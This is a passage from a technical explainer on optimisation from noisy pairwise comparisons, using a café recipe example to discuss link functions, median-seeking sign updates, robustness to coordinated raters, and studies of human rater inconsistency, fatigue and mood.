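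For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, d · log(1/ε) is about 460, while d²ε⁻³ is ten billion. These figures omit constants and refer to different targets, a direction for the first and G for the second, but the gap is still enormous. Bounded error belongs with the smaller figure, since a fixed number of repeated votes per question makes the answers nearly exact. A theorem that assumes bounded error can therefore be far too optimistic about high-precision learning from people, even if p is only slightly above one half.

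### What does knowing the link add?

Some methods assume that the learner knows γ. In *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback*, Lu, Jadav and colleagues (2026) divide an estimate like the one above by γ to get an approximate gradient in the units of f. They can then pass it to standard gradient-based algorithms.

Their setting is harder than the café's because the objective may change arbitrarily from round to round. The learner's regret is the total excess dissatisfaction with the cups it serves, compared with the best fixed recipe in hindsight. Over T rounds, regret grows at most like T^(3/4) for convex objectives. Up to logarithmic factors, it grows at most like T^(2/3) if the objectives are also smooth or strongly convex, and like √T if they are both. At the √T rate, making the average regret per round ten times smaller takes about 100 times as many rounds.

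The assumption that γ is known matters less in the basic convex case, where the step length is inversely proportional to the size of the estimated gradient. γ cancels out, leaving a sign update with steps that shrink like 1/√t. In the strongly convex case, the algorithm combines the estimate with a known curvature, so both must be in the same units, which requires knowing γ. If the café overestimated γ tenfold, its steps would be ten times too short.

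The café can't learn γ from comparisons, so it has to get the value another way. If f only serves to explain people's choices, the café can define one point as the difference at which the better cup wins 73% of the time, which makes γ equal to ¼ under Bradley–Terry. But if dissatisfaction has its own units, such as lost sales, the café would have to measure γ.

Knowing the whole curve lets a learner recover the size of the gap. In principle it could estimate the winning share p and calculate log(p/(1 − p)), but this gives biased results with a finite number of votes, and an infinite gap if the votes are unanimous. *Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons* gives an unbiased alternative. The learner repeats the question until the answer changes. If the first k answers agree, it estimates the gap as

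±(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k),

with the sign given by the option that won those k times. A customer who answers 38, 38, 38 and then 44 produces an estimate of 1.83 points. The rule is exact on average because

log(p/(1 − p)) = Σ (p^m − (1 − p)^m)/m, summed over m = 1, 2, 3, ...,

and p^m is the probability that the first m answers all favour the same given option. The probit link of Thurstone's model has a similar rule with different coefficients.

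The expected number of answers is 1 + e^t + e^(−t) for a gap of t. Easy pairs need the most answers because the learner has to wait for a mistake. A tie takes three answers on average, while the gap of 12 between 38 and 44 grams takes about 163,000. In simulations, keeping the largest gaps near 1.5 points gave the best balance between the number of answers and noise.

This estimator gives guarantees for objectives with kinks, where the slope can jump. The method looks for a point near which some weighted average of the slopes is small, as at the bottom of |x|, where slopes of −1 and +1 cancel. It needs on the order of d² comparisons, while methods that use function values need on the order of d. Most random directions barely change f, and a function-value difference captures that small change, whereas a comparison adds noise of about the same size in every direction. The paper also proves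 that the d² is unavoidable when the noise is large relative to the gaps, even if the link is known.

Methods for an unknown link can also handle functions with kinks. Chen and colleagues start each probe from a random point near x to estimate the comparison gradient averaged over a small neighbourhood. For a neighbourhood of fixed size, this takes on the order of d²ε⁻³ comparisons.

Knowing the link may help little in practice. *Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons* reports simulations in which a small neural network learned to predict diabetes progression from comparisons of its average error. The sign update reached an error of 0.493, slightly lower than the 0.503 of the method that used the link. The simple biased calculation from vote shares came within 0.01 of the unbiased estimator. In a separate run with noisier answers, using the wrong curve or misjudging the noise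 level by a factor of two changed the final error by at most 0.1, from a baseline of 0.68. A computer generated all these answers from a smooth link, so the simulations don't test whether people's answers follow one.

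## What does the learner settle on when raters disagree or answer badly?

When raters want different things, the sign update settles near a typical rater's favourite, which isn't always the option with the lowest average cost. Suppose rater ξ has the cost

½‖x − ξ‖²,

so that ξ now also stands for the recipe this rater likes best. If m is the average of these ideals, the average cost is

½‖x − m‖² + ½s², with s² = E‖ξ − m‖²,

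and it is lowest at x = m.

### Equal pulls lead to the median

The rater's slope at x is x − ξ. By the direction lemma of Saha and colleagues, this rater's answers move the recipe on average by

η · (c/√d) · (ξ − x)/‖ξ − x‖.

This step points straight at the rater's ideal, and its length is the same whether the ideal is one gram away or a hundred. The recipe settles where these steps cancel on average. That point is the geometric median of the ideals, which minimizes the average distance E‖x − ξ‖ to them. With one ingredient, it is the ordinary median.

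Suppose three raters want 0, 0 and 9 grams of cinnamon in a recipe. At any amount between 0 and 9, two of them want less and one wants more, so the learner settles on 0, the median. The average loss, measured as half the squared distance from each rater's preferred amount, is 13.5 there and 9 at the mean of 3 grams. If the third rater wanted 900 grams, the mean would rise to 300, but the learner would still settle on 0.

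Something similar happens with two ingredients. Suppose three customers' favourite amounts of sugar and cocoa, in grams, are (30, 30), (50, 30) and (40, 60). The mean is (40, 40), while the geometric median is about (40, 35.8), the point where lines to the three favourites meet at equal angles. If the third customer wanted 90 grams of cocoa instead of 60, the mean would move to (40, 50) but the geometric median wouldn't move.

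With these costs, settling on the median can only do so much damage. Call the geometric median q. Then

‖q − m‖ ≤ E‖q − ξ‖ ≤ E‖m − ξ‖ ≤ s.

The middle step holds because no point has a smaller average distance to the ideals than q. The excess cost ½‖q − m‖² is therefore at most ½s², so the average cost at q is at most twice the minimum. The average cost comes close to double the minimum when slightly more than half of the raters want one thing and the rest want another. In the café where 70% of customers are like Ana and 30% are like Ben, the sign update ends at Ana's 50 grams, with an average dissatisfaction of 120. The lowest possible average is 84, at 44 grams.

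A different learner could compute the mean from the same kind of answers. At each level of cinnamon between 0 and 9, one third of the raters want more, and above 9 nobody does. Adding up that share over the range gives 9 × ⅓ = 3, the mean. But this works only because the learner is built on the correct assumption that all three costs have the same shape and all three raters care equally.

### Strong and weak preferences can look the same

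Without that knowledge, no method can reliably find the best option on average. Saha and colleagues prove this using two problems, each with two options (A and B) and raters who never make mistakes.

| | Cost to 99% of raters | Cost to 1% of raters | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, option A | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Problem 1, option B | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Problem 2, option A | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0099 |
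| Problem 2, option B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

Option B wins 99% of comparisons in both problems, but it is better on average only in problem 2. The answers follow the same pattern in both, so a learner can't distinguish the problems, no matter how many raters answer.

Choosing B in problem 1 does little harm because the margin is only 0.0001, but that depends on the numbers chosen. If B's cost to the unlucky 1% of raters were 100 instead of 1, as it might be for an undeclared allergen, B's average cost would be about 100 times A's, and B would still win 99% of comparisons. The harm is limited only if costs are limited. When every cost lies between 0 and 1, an option that wins a share w of comparisons can be worse on average by at most 1 − w. This limit is 0.01 for an option that wins 99% of comparisons and 0.49 for one that wins 51%.

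Pairwise comparisons sometimes cannot reveal even the direction of the average slope. Chen and colleagues prove this with two problems, each with two equally common types of rater. The raters' costs are 3z and −z in the first problem and z and −3z in the second, so the average slope is +1 in the first and −1 in the second. In both, half of the raters prefer the smaller z in every pair and half prefer the larger. Any method that names a direction must therefore be wrong at least half of the time in one of the two problems.

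This also shows that bounded error guarantees little when raters disagree. Raters who disagree but never make mistakes satisfy it for every p, as well as the weaker condition of Jamieson and colleagues, yet their answers don't reveal which direction to move in. The convergence rates that Saha and colleagues prove therefore apply only to a single fixed objective.

### How slips reveal strength of preference

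Raters who sometimes slip on close pairs give away more than raters who never do. Under a smooth link, Chen and colleagues prove that

G(x) = γ · E[∇f(x; ξ)],

where G is the comparison gradient from the previous section and γ is the slope of the link at zero gap. For a close pair, each rater's chance of picking an option differs from one half by about γ times that rater's own gap. Someone who cares three times as much leans three times as far from a coin flip, so the average over raters has the right weights.

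In the example with costs 3z and −z, suppose Bradley–Terry raters compare z = 0 with z = 0.1. Those with cost 3z pick 0 about 57% of the time, and those with cost −z pick 0 about 47.5% of the time. Overall, raters pick 0 in 52.5% of comparisons, compared with 47.5% in the other problem, so about 1,100 answers are enough to tell the two problems apart with 95% confidence.

The options have to be close enough for raters to be unsure. At 42 grams of sugar, Ana's slope is −16 and Ben's is 24, so less sugar is better on average. If the two cups are 0.1 grams apart, the one with less sugar wins 54% of the time, and about 370 answers are enough to show that it is better. If they are one gram apart, Ana and Ben are practically certain of opposite answers, and the café would need about 200 trillion answers to show the same thing. If customers were a hundred times less sensitive to differences in sugar,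 cups 10 grams apart would work as well as cups 0.1 grams apart do now.

The distance between the cups therefore decides whether the sign update approaches the mean or the median. For the three raters who want 0, 0 and 9 grams of cinnamon, with Bradley–Terry answers and cups at x + h and x − h, the recipe rests where

2 tanh(hx) = tanh(h(9 − x)).

| Distance between the cups, 2h (grams) | Resting point (grams) |
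|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.05 |

Chen and colleagues' guarantee for their estimator of G has the same limitation. Its error bound includes the average cubed length of the raters' gradients, which is large when raters feel strongly or disagree widely. When they disagree more, the options have to be closer together and the learner needs more answers.

### Careful raters count for more

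The formula for G requires every rater to have the same γ. Chen and colleagues let the link differ from rater to rater in other ways, but they assume that its slope at zero gap does not. If rater ξ has a slope of γ_ξ instead, the same calculation gives

G(x) = E[γ_ξ ∇f(x; ξ)] = E[γ_ξ] · ∇f(x) + Cov(γ_ξ, ∇f(x; ξ)).

The learner then minimises a weighted average of the raters' costs, with weight γ_ξ on each rater. If reliability is unrelated to taste, the covariance is zero and the target stays where it was. Otherwise the target moves towards the tastes of careful raters. Suppose Ana's half of the customers taste attentively, while Ben's half are in a hurry and have a third of the sensitivity. The learner's target is then (3 × 50 + 30)/4 = 45 grams, where average dissatisfaction is 125 instead of 100.

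Weights also appear when raters make errors at a fixed rate. A rater who answers correctly with probability p has a weight of 2p − 1, so the sign update settles on a weighted median. If two raters who want no cinnamon are each right 70% of the time, and one who wants 9 grams is right 95% of the time, the total weight is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 towards 0 and 0.9 towards 9. The recipe therefore ends at 9 grams, even though most of the raters want none.

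The café could correct for fixed slip rates if it knew who gave each answer. It would repeat some questions to each customer, estimate p, and multiply that customer's steps by 1/(2p − 1). This correction isn't possible under a smooth link, because comparisons can't separate a rater's γ from the scale of that rater's costs. Someone who cares twice as much about sugar gives the same answers as someone who tastes it twice as keenly, although only the first should get twice the weight.

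### Two proofs that seem to contradict this

Two papers from December 2025 present convergence proofs for objectives that vary with the rater's state, when the only feedback is comparisons or rankings. Neither proof overturns the impossibility results.

In *Explicit and Non-asymptotic Query Complexities of Rank-Based Zeroth-order Algorithm* (Ye, 2025), one rater ranks N random variations of the current recipe, and the learner moves towards the average of the best quarter and away from the average of the worst quarter. Ye concludes that rankings are as efficient as function values. But both theorems set the step length in proportion to ‖∇f(x; ξ)‖, the steepness of that rater's own objective, which a ranking doesn't contain. If a rater's objective were multiplied by three, the ranking would stay the same but the prescribed step would triple.

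With such steps the learner reaches the mean. At 3 grams of cinnamon, the two raters who want none each have a slope of 3 and the third has a slope of −6, so steps in those proportions cancel. A learner that sees only rankings has to use some other step length. If that length is preset, each rater again moves the recipe about equally far, and the recipe goes back to the median.

Ye's other conditions exclude most raters of interest. No rater's gradient may come close to zero anywhere, which rules out any rater with a favourite recipe. The strongly convex case also requires the average squared gradient to stay below a fixed limit everywhere, but strong convexity makes it grow without limit far from the optimum. The proof also relies on the claim that the top quarter of a set of standard normal numbers will very likely all exceed 2. This is very unlikely, because only about 2% of such numbers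 exceed 2. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would probably repair the argument, with worse constants.

The other paper, *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons*, needs no hidden information, but its guarantee is weaker than its abstract suggests. After T comparisons, the average gradient length is at most of order

T^(−1/2) + σ + σ_f,

where σ and σ_f are the standard deviations of the raters' gradients and of their costs. Only the first term shrinks with more comparisons. For Ana and Ben σ is 20, so the theorem permits an average slope of at least 20, which allows the recipe to stay 10 grams from the best one forever. Stopping at the median is entirely compatible with that.

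### How far can a determined group push the result?

An advantage of ignoring the strength of preferences is that one answer moves the recipe by at most η, however extreme the opinion behind it. A customer who lies can't move it further than an honest one.

Suppose 10% of customers always ask for more sugar, whatever is in the cups. Let q be the share of honest customers whose favourite lies below the current recipe. The pulls balance when

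0.9(1 − q) + 0.1 = 0.9q,

which gives q = 1/1.8 ≈ 0.56. The recipe rests at about the 56th percentile of honest favourites instead of the 50th. For a group with share a, the percentile is 1/(2(1 − a)). The last column of the table uses the café where favourites follow a normal distribution with mean 40 grams and standard deviation 10.

| Share that always asks for more | Percentile of honest favourites | Resting point (grams) |
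|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56th | 41.4 |
| 20% | 62.5th | 43.2 |
| 30% | 71st | 45.7 |
| 40% | 83rd | 49.7 |
| 49% | 98th | 60.6 |

At 50%, the sugar rises indefinitely. If the café instead averaged customers' stated favourite amounts, the 10% could write down 1,000 grams and move the average from 40 to 136 grams.

The guarantee concerns percentiles, so its meaning in grams depends on the honest customers' favourites. If half of them are like Ana and half are like Ben, nobody's favourite lies between 30 and 50 grams. A group of just 1% can then move the recipe to 50 grams and keep it there.

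The group can also cause a larger shift when there are more ingredients. Suppose the favourites have the same spread in every ingredient and the group always pushes in one fixed direction. The small-slope approximation from the analysis of symmetric tilts then gives a shift of about 1.8 grams with two ingredients and 11 grams with 100. The 11-gram shift is still relatively small, because with 100 ingredients a typical customer's favourite is about 100 grams from the centre.

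A learner that tries to account for strength of preference loses much of this protection. In the café with normally distributed favourites, suppose the honest customers follow Bradley–Terry. When the cups are 10 grams apart, nearly all the honest customers are certain of their answers, and the 10% group moves the recipe by about 1.4 grams. When the cups are 0.01 grams apart, the honest customers are almost guessing while the group still answers with complete certainty, and the recipe moves by about 11 grams. When the cups are 0.001 grams apart, it moves by more than 100 grams.

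The café can't tell from the comparisons whether a customer who insists on one option every time is lying or has an allergy. The learner must either give strong preferences extra weight and accept that people can fake them, or treat all preferences equally and sometimes overrule people who have a lot at stake.

### Voting when some judgements are wildly off

Honest raters can also make extreme errors. Kornilov and colleagues study heavy-tailed noise, where the perceived cost of an option is occasionally so far off that the variance may be infinite. They prove that their majority-vote version of the sign update brings the average gradient length below ε with high probability after on the order of

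d³/ε⁶

comparisons. On the order of d/ε² of these are steps, and each step needs up to (d/ε²)² votes, because a smaller ε means shorter steps and therefore closer pairs. Making ε half as large takes four times as many steps and 16 times as many votes per step, or 64 times as many answers in total.

The weight of the tails affects only the constant in the bound. The theorem assumes a finite average of |f(x, ξ) − f(x)|^κ. Lowering κ from 2, which is bounded variance, to 1.5 roughly triples the number of votes in the bound, and lowering it from 2 to 1.1 multiplies that number by about 84. If the learner instead averages many noisy costs for each option and compares the averages, heavier tails increase the exponent, from 6 at κ = 2 to 8 at κ = 1.5 and 24 at κ = 1.1. Averaging works without symmetric noise, but it requires numerical costs, which raters don't provide.

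Kornilov and colleagues assume that the errors in perceived cost have a symmetric distribution with a single peak, so that each vote is more likely to be right than wrong. Lopsided tastes break that assumption. At 2 grams of cinnamon, a small increase would lower the average cost, but only one rater in three wants it. A randomly chosen rater gives the right answer 33% of the time, and a majority vote among three raters gives it 26% of the time. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a right answer falls towards zero.

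The researchers also used the version without voting to train a language model, RoBERTa-large, with a computer comparing training losses in place of a person. It reached 63.8% accuracy on a language inference task, while a similar method that used the size of the differences reached 58.7%. On two other tasks the methods were within 0.3 percentage points of each other. Discarding the size of each difference therefore did no harm on these tasks, but every comparison measured the same objective, so the experiment didn't test what happens when people have conflicting tastes.

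### What if the errors shrink over time?

People may get better at judging as they gain experience. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, model this by adding an error c_t to the gap in round t before a smooth link turns the gap into a probability. An adversary picks the error after seeing both options, subject to

|c_t| ≤ C · t^(ρ−1),

where ρ lies between 0 and 1. With ρ = 1 the limit stays constant, as in bounded gap noise, and with a smaller ρ it falls over time. The total error over T rounds is of order T^ρ.

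They state that regret must be at least of order

d · max(√T, T^ρ),

even for a learner who knows ρ, and they give an algorithm that matches this up to logarithmic factors. Errors that fade at least as fast as 1/√t therefore don't change the rate. If they fade more slowly, they dominate. With ρ = 0.75 and T = 10,000, √T is 100 and T^ρ is 1,000. Earlier lower bounds for adversaries who can flip whole answers have the same form, with the total amount of corruption in place of T^ρ. Cheng and colleagues take this as a hint that fading errors are no easier to handle than arbitrary ones with the same total. They don't claim more, because the earlier results concern different kinds of objective.

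The lemma behind the lower bound is too strong as stated. It uses quadratic objectives with known curvature and a learner who receives noisy scores. With one ingredient, ρ = 1 and C = 0.1, it implies that the learner loses at least 0.025 per round on average. But the learner can try two distant options many times and use the difference between their average scores to estimate the best option to within about 0.1. If the learner chooses that estimate from then on, it loses only about 0.1²/2 = 0.005 per round.

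The total loss also grows with T for other objectives. Suppose the best recipe has either slightly more or slightly less than 40 grams of sugar, and the two possible objectives differ only near 40, as in the examples Chen and colleagues use for their lower bounds. The learner then can't tell which objective is the true one by comparing cups far from 40 grams. If the gaps under the two objectives never differ by more than the permitted error, an adversary can make the answers identical in both cases. Whatever the learner serves, it loses about as much as that error in every round under at least one of the objectives, which adds up to order T^ρ.

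## How inconsistent are human raters, and how much do mood and fatigue matter?

When people judge the same pair twice, their answers differ 1 or 2% of the time if one option is clearly better, and 20 to 30% of the time if the options are close. Two different people disagree more often. The most careful study of tiredness found no effect, and there is little direct evidence about mood, though researchers often suggest either as the cause of inconsistency.

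### Asking the same person twice

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as expected years of life gained and time on the waiting list. In the larger of two experiments, the researchers analysed responses from 52 people who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They showed six of the pairs twice in every session, shuffling the features and sometimes swapping the patients to make repeats harder to recognise.

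People gave their own usual answer 99.0 to 99.6% of the time on three pairs with an obvious answer, and 85.8 to 87.9% of the time on three contested pairs. Even someone tossing a coin gives their "usual" answer at least half the time, so a more informative measure is how often two answers from the same person match. The published averages and standard deviations imply a match about 80% of the time for the contested pairs and 98 to 99% for the obvious ones.

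Misclicks explain little of this inconsistency, because people had to confirm each choice in a window and went back in fewer than 2% of cases. Carelessness doesn't explain it well either, because people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. For one contested pair, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the others.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. They departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, and more often on pairs with more trade-offs.

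Repeat judgements of chatbot replies are rarer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of replies again after three days and preferred the same reply 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called one reply "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". Some of the changes may have been to "about the same", which was also an option. With so few judgements, the difference between 74% and 59% has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could be chance.

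Scores can vary even more. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe an annotator who rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They selected such cases because the scores differed, so the example doesn't show how common this is. In 17% of cases in a set of harm ratings, people scored two wordings of essentially the same request more than 30 points apart.

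Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this inconsistency is not symmetric noise. The less consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of the 13-point difference could be a ceiling effect, because an annotator who rates almost everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

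### How often do two people agree?

For pairs of language-model replies, *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement between human annotators on 300 samples, compared with 60 to 75% in earlier work. In *HREF* (2024), agreement ranged from 59.5 to 74.3% depending on the type of task, even though all the annotators had passed a test that required judging at least nine out of ten easy pairs correctly.

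Both studies let annotators call a tie, so one person could call a tie where another picked a winner. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged 120 pairs, and 63% of their disagreements were of this kind. When both people picked a winner, Cohen's kappa averaged 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The researchers had already removed a sixth annotator who agreed less with the others.

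*SocialArena* (2026) had three annotators each choose one of four labels for every item. All three agreed on 39% of items, and exactly two agreed on 53%. Two randomly chosen annotators therefore agreed about 57% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

Agreement can also be close to chance. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people comparing the psychological depth of model outputs agreed barely more than 50% of the time. One annotator favoured models that reason before answering in 70 to 80% of comparisons on most criteria, while another mostly preferred models that don't. The paper suggests that the annotators weighted the criteria differently, because each one's overall choices tended to match their judgements on particular criteria. This is plausible, but the match doesn't rule out random error, since a passing first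 impression of a text could influence every judgement an annotator makes about it.

Averages can be stable even when individual answers are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026) repeatedly split its human judgements about advertising in chatbot replies into random halves and found that the average preferences had a split-half reliability of about 0.97. Both halves contained the same mix of tastes and biases, so this shows only that the result is reproducible.

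### What does 73% agreement say about accuracy?

Suppose two raters agree on 73% of pairs. If each is right with probability p and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

A = p² + (1 − p)².

Solving for p, and assuming that raters do better than chance, gives

p = ½(1 + √(2A − 1)).

An agreement rate of A = 0.73 implies that each rater is right about 84% of the time. Agreement of 60% implies 72% accuracy, and agreement of 80% implies 89%.

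This calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that all raters get the same 46% of pairs right and guess on the other 54%. Two raters agree on all of the first group and half of the second, so they again agree on 73% of pairs. But their average accuracy is 73% instead of 84%, and on the hard pairs it is 50%.

In general, write a for the advantage p − ½ on a given pair. Averaging over pairs gives

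A = ½ + 2E[a²].

Agreement therefore depends on the average squared advantage, so easy pairs count for more than they do in average accuracy. If nobody does worse than chance on any pair, 73% agreement is compatible with any average accuracy between 73% and 84%. When a learner is close to its target, most of the pairs it needs compared are hard, so accuracy on them may be below even 73%.

The calculation also fails when raters have different tastes. If 84% of people sincerely prefer one option in every pair and 16% prefer the other, agreement is again 73%, although nobody has made a mistake. The 84% would then be the size of the majority, which may prefer the option that is worse on average, as with the undeclared allergen. If raters share a bias, their errors aren't independent, so they can agree on nearly everything and still be wrong.

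### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In their book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide inconsistency in judgement into three parts. Level noise is a lasting difference in how generous people are overall. Pattern noise is a person's particular reaction to particular cases, as when one customer always dislikes cocoa. Occasion noise is the part that would change if the same person judged the same case on another day. *Precision in the Face of Noise* gives the book's formulas:

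mean squared error = bias² + system noise²
system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise².

Occasion noise here is part of pattern noise, and the rest is stable pattern noise.

A pairwise comparison removes all level noise and any occasion noise that shifts both cups equally, because equal shifts cancel out, as the tired customer's 30 points did. It keeps stable pattern noise and any passing reaction to one particular cup. Both kinds of noise count once per cup, so if the reactions to the two cups are independent, their variance doubles, as in Thurstone's model.

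How much a comparison helps depends on the size of the level noise. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews of grant applications and traced only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement to stable reviewer tendencies. Level noise could still be large, because this figure concerns how far reviewers deviate from the average, whether above or below it. If half of the reviewers always scored one point too high and half one point too low, they would all deviate about equally, and the reviewers' share would be close to zero. The largest share, 55.2%, was residual variation, in which stable pattern noise can't be separated from occasion noise using one-off reviews.

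Studies in which people rate the same things twice can separate these kinds of noise. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* compares how well people's ratings correlate with other people's and with their own earlier ratings. The correlation between people gives the share of the variation that comes from common taste. The amount by which the correlation with their own earlier ratings is higher gives the share from private taste, which is stable pattern noise. These correlations ignore level noise. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* provides similar figures for how much people like a voice.

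| What people rated | Common taste | Private taste | Not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a face | 79% | 8% | 13% |
| Dominance of a face | 37% | 25% | 38% |
| Liking of a voice | about 12–20% | about 29–37% | about 51% |

As questions become less factual, more of the variation in ratings comes from personal taste and passing reactions. Annotators comparing chatbot replies could face questions anywhere in this range, from which reply gets a sum right to which joke is funnier.

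### Does fatigue make people judge worse?

Fatigue could make answers more random, or it could bias them in one direction, for example towards whichever option takes less thought. Most studies look for the second effect.

The most famous study of decision fatigue found that judges granted parole much more often in the morning and just after a food break. Critics mainly argued that the study overestimated the effect, according to Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. One later analysis, described by Success, showed that the way cases are scheduled within a session could produce the same pattern even if the judge never tired.

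Andersson and colleagues studied 231,076 calls to 174 nurses at a Swedish medical helpline. They fixed their hypotheses and methods before they had access to the data. In the afternoon, nurses finishing a morning shift worked alongside nurses who had just started, and calls reached them practically at random. The nurses finishing their shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while those who had just started had worked for 0.6 hours and taken about four.

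If fatigue made nurses more cautious, the first group should have rated calls as more urgent, but their ratings were only 0.05 standard deviations higher (95% interval −0.002 to 0.102). Comparing calls before and after breaks didn't show the predicted effect either. In all four main tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely under no effect than under the predicted effect.

The share of calls that nurses rated most urgent rose from 14.8% at about eight in the morning to 21.1% around midnight. People who call at midnight probably have different problems from those who call at eight, and an analysis that ignored this would have attributed the rise to fatigue.

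The study provides less evidence about random errors. If tired nurses rated some calls too high and others too low, the errors could cancel out and leave their average unchanged. But the nurses should then choose their own most common rating for a type of complaint less often. The odds of choosing it were 7% higher at the end of a shift and 9% lower before a break, but both uncertainty intervals include no change. So there is no clear sign that tired nurses answer more randomly, though a direct test would have to give the same nurse the same call twice.

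Other evidence is mixed. *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) covered 82 studies and found a significant effect in 45% of the tests, according to The Decision Lab's *Why do we make worse decisions at the end of the day?* Chance alone would produce about 5%. But Andersson and colleagues point out that researchers in this field have usually looked for patterns after the fact and could choose among many definitions of fatigue, which can produce significant results where there is no effect.

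Ego depletion is a related theory that self-control runs down with use. In 2016, Martin Hagger, Nikos Chatzisarantis and colleagues tested it on 2,141 people in 23 laboratories, all using the same protocol. The effect was 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.15, as summarised in Risely's *decision fatigue*.

Learning can look like fatigue. Some participants in the study by Keswani and colleagues relied on fewer features of the patients in later sessions. They may have tired of the task or worked out what mattered to them.

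### And mood?

The evidence on mood consists mostly of examples from other kinds of judgement. A McKinsey Quarterly interview about *Noise* mentions that judges' sentences can vary with the outside temperature, and getAbstract's *You've Got a "Noise" Problem and You Don't Even Know It* repeats the book's example of a football result affecting a judge's mood. Even if these effects are large, they may not carry over to comparisons, because a general shift in mood cancels out when two items are compared.

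Boerstler and colleagues list temporary moods among the possible reasons why people changed their answers, but they didn't measure mood. Theorists who use mood to motivate a noise model are therefore relying on a reasonable guess. The kidney studies do show that a person's answers vary, and that the closeness of the options predicts this variation better than haste does.

### Do errors follow the noise models?

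Under a smooth link, errors become more common as the gap between two options' scores shrinks. Boerstler and colleagues tested this by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers to estimate how that person scored each patient. On the contested pairs, people answered more consistently when their scores for the two patients were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43. Keswani and colleagues found the same tendency in their larger sample.

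The shape of the curve is less clear. A straight line fitted by Boerstler and colleagues predicts that people give their usual answer 86% of the time even when the two scores are equal, whereas coin flips would give about 60% with this number of repeats. This could mean that people keep a fixed advantage over chance on the closest pairs, as bounded error assumes. But a straight line overestimates consistency when the gap is zero if the true curve levels off for large gaps, and the simple scores may be tied where the person sees a clear winner.

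Repeated answers to the contested pairs are more direct evidence against a fixed floor on accuracy. On each pair, three or four people gave their usual answer less than 60% of the time, as they would if they were guessing, while 15 to 23 people never changed their answer. A floor well above one half may therefore hold for some people and fail for others. It would take hundreds of repeats to tell whether the less consistent group had a slight preference or none.

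The floor is lower still if the café asks a random person each time. On one contested pair, people chose the first patient in 52.9% of answers, so whichever patient is better by some average standard, a randomly chosen answer is right at most 52.9% of the time. A majority vote would need about 800 independent answers to identify even the more popular choice with 95% confidence.

Very easy pairs test bounded gap noise, which permits no errors once the gap exceeds Δ. People departed from their usual answer on 0.4 to 1.0% of the obvious kidney questions. The rate was probably higher before the researchers excluded inattentive participants. Keswani and colleagues excluded 183 of their 1,410 participants (13%) for failing at least one attention check, such as by giving the kidney to a patient who was certain to reject it. Strictly bounded gap noise doesn't allow errors on such easy pairs, but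 a smooth link does, and so does bounded gap noise with a small rate of slips added. Distinguishing the last two requires error rates at several large gaps, because slips would keep the rate constant while a smooth link would make it fall towards zero.

### A design that separates the sources

To separate slips, changing states and lasting disagreement, researchers can show each person the same pairs twice in one session and again on other days. They then calculate three rates of agreement:

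- A₁, between two answers from one person in the same session
- A₂, between answers from one person on different days
- A₃, between answers from different people.

The formula for agreement explains why this works. Let a now be the probability that a person picks the first option on a given day, minus one half, so that it can be negative. A₁ depends on the average of a² itself. In A₂, each person's a is averaged over days before squaring, and in A₃ it is averaged over people as well. As a result,

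A₁ − A₂ is twice the variance of a from day to day, and A₂ − A₃ is twice the variance of a between people.

Suppose the café finds A₁ = 0.90, A₂ = 0.84 and A₃ = 0.73. Of the 27 percentage points of disagreement between customers, 10 come from slips, 6 from states that change between days, and 11 from lasting differences in taste. The café could reduce the first part by repeating the question immediately and the second by asking again on other days, but neither would reduce the third.

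The contested pairs in the study by Boerstler and colleagues allow part of this calculation. Two answers from the same person, nearly always given on different days, matched about 80% of the time. Two answers from different people matched about 54%, 50% and 60% of the time on the three pairs. Lasting disagreement therefore accounts for 20 to 30 percentage points, and slips and changing states together account for about 20. Both kidney studies showed pairs twice per session, so their design can also separate slips from states, but their main measure of stability pools all the sessions.

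People in this design may remember their first answer and repeat it, which raises A₁ and makes slips look like changes between days. Asking other questions in between and reversing the order make this less likely. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did both when it asked people how similar two replies were. It also included pairs of identical replies to check directly for slips, and people gave 31 of 32 the highest similarity score.

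With answers from three or more days, researchers can also tell passing moods from lasting changes of mind. If moods come and go, answers five days apart should match as often as answers one day apart, but if people are changing their minds, agreement should fall as the interval grows. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and found a weak trend towards lower agreement between models at longer intervals (correlation −0.12).

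To attribute the remaining changes to mood, researchers would have to record or influence raters' moods at each session. To test for fatigue, they could randomly place the repeated pairs near the start or the end of a long session and compare A₁ between the two positions. None of these comparisons would reveal a bias that all raters share.

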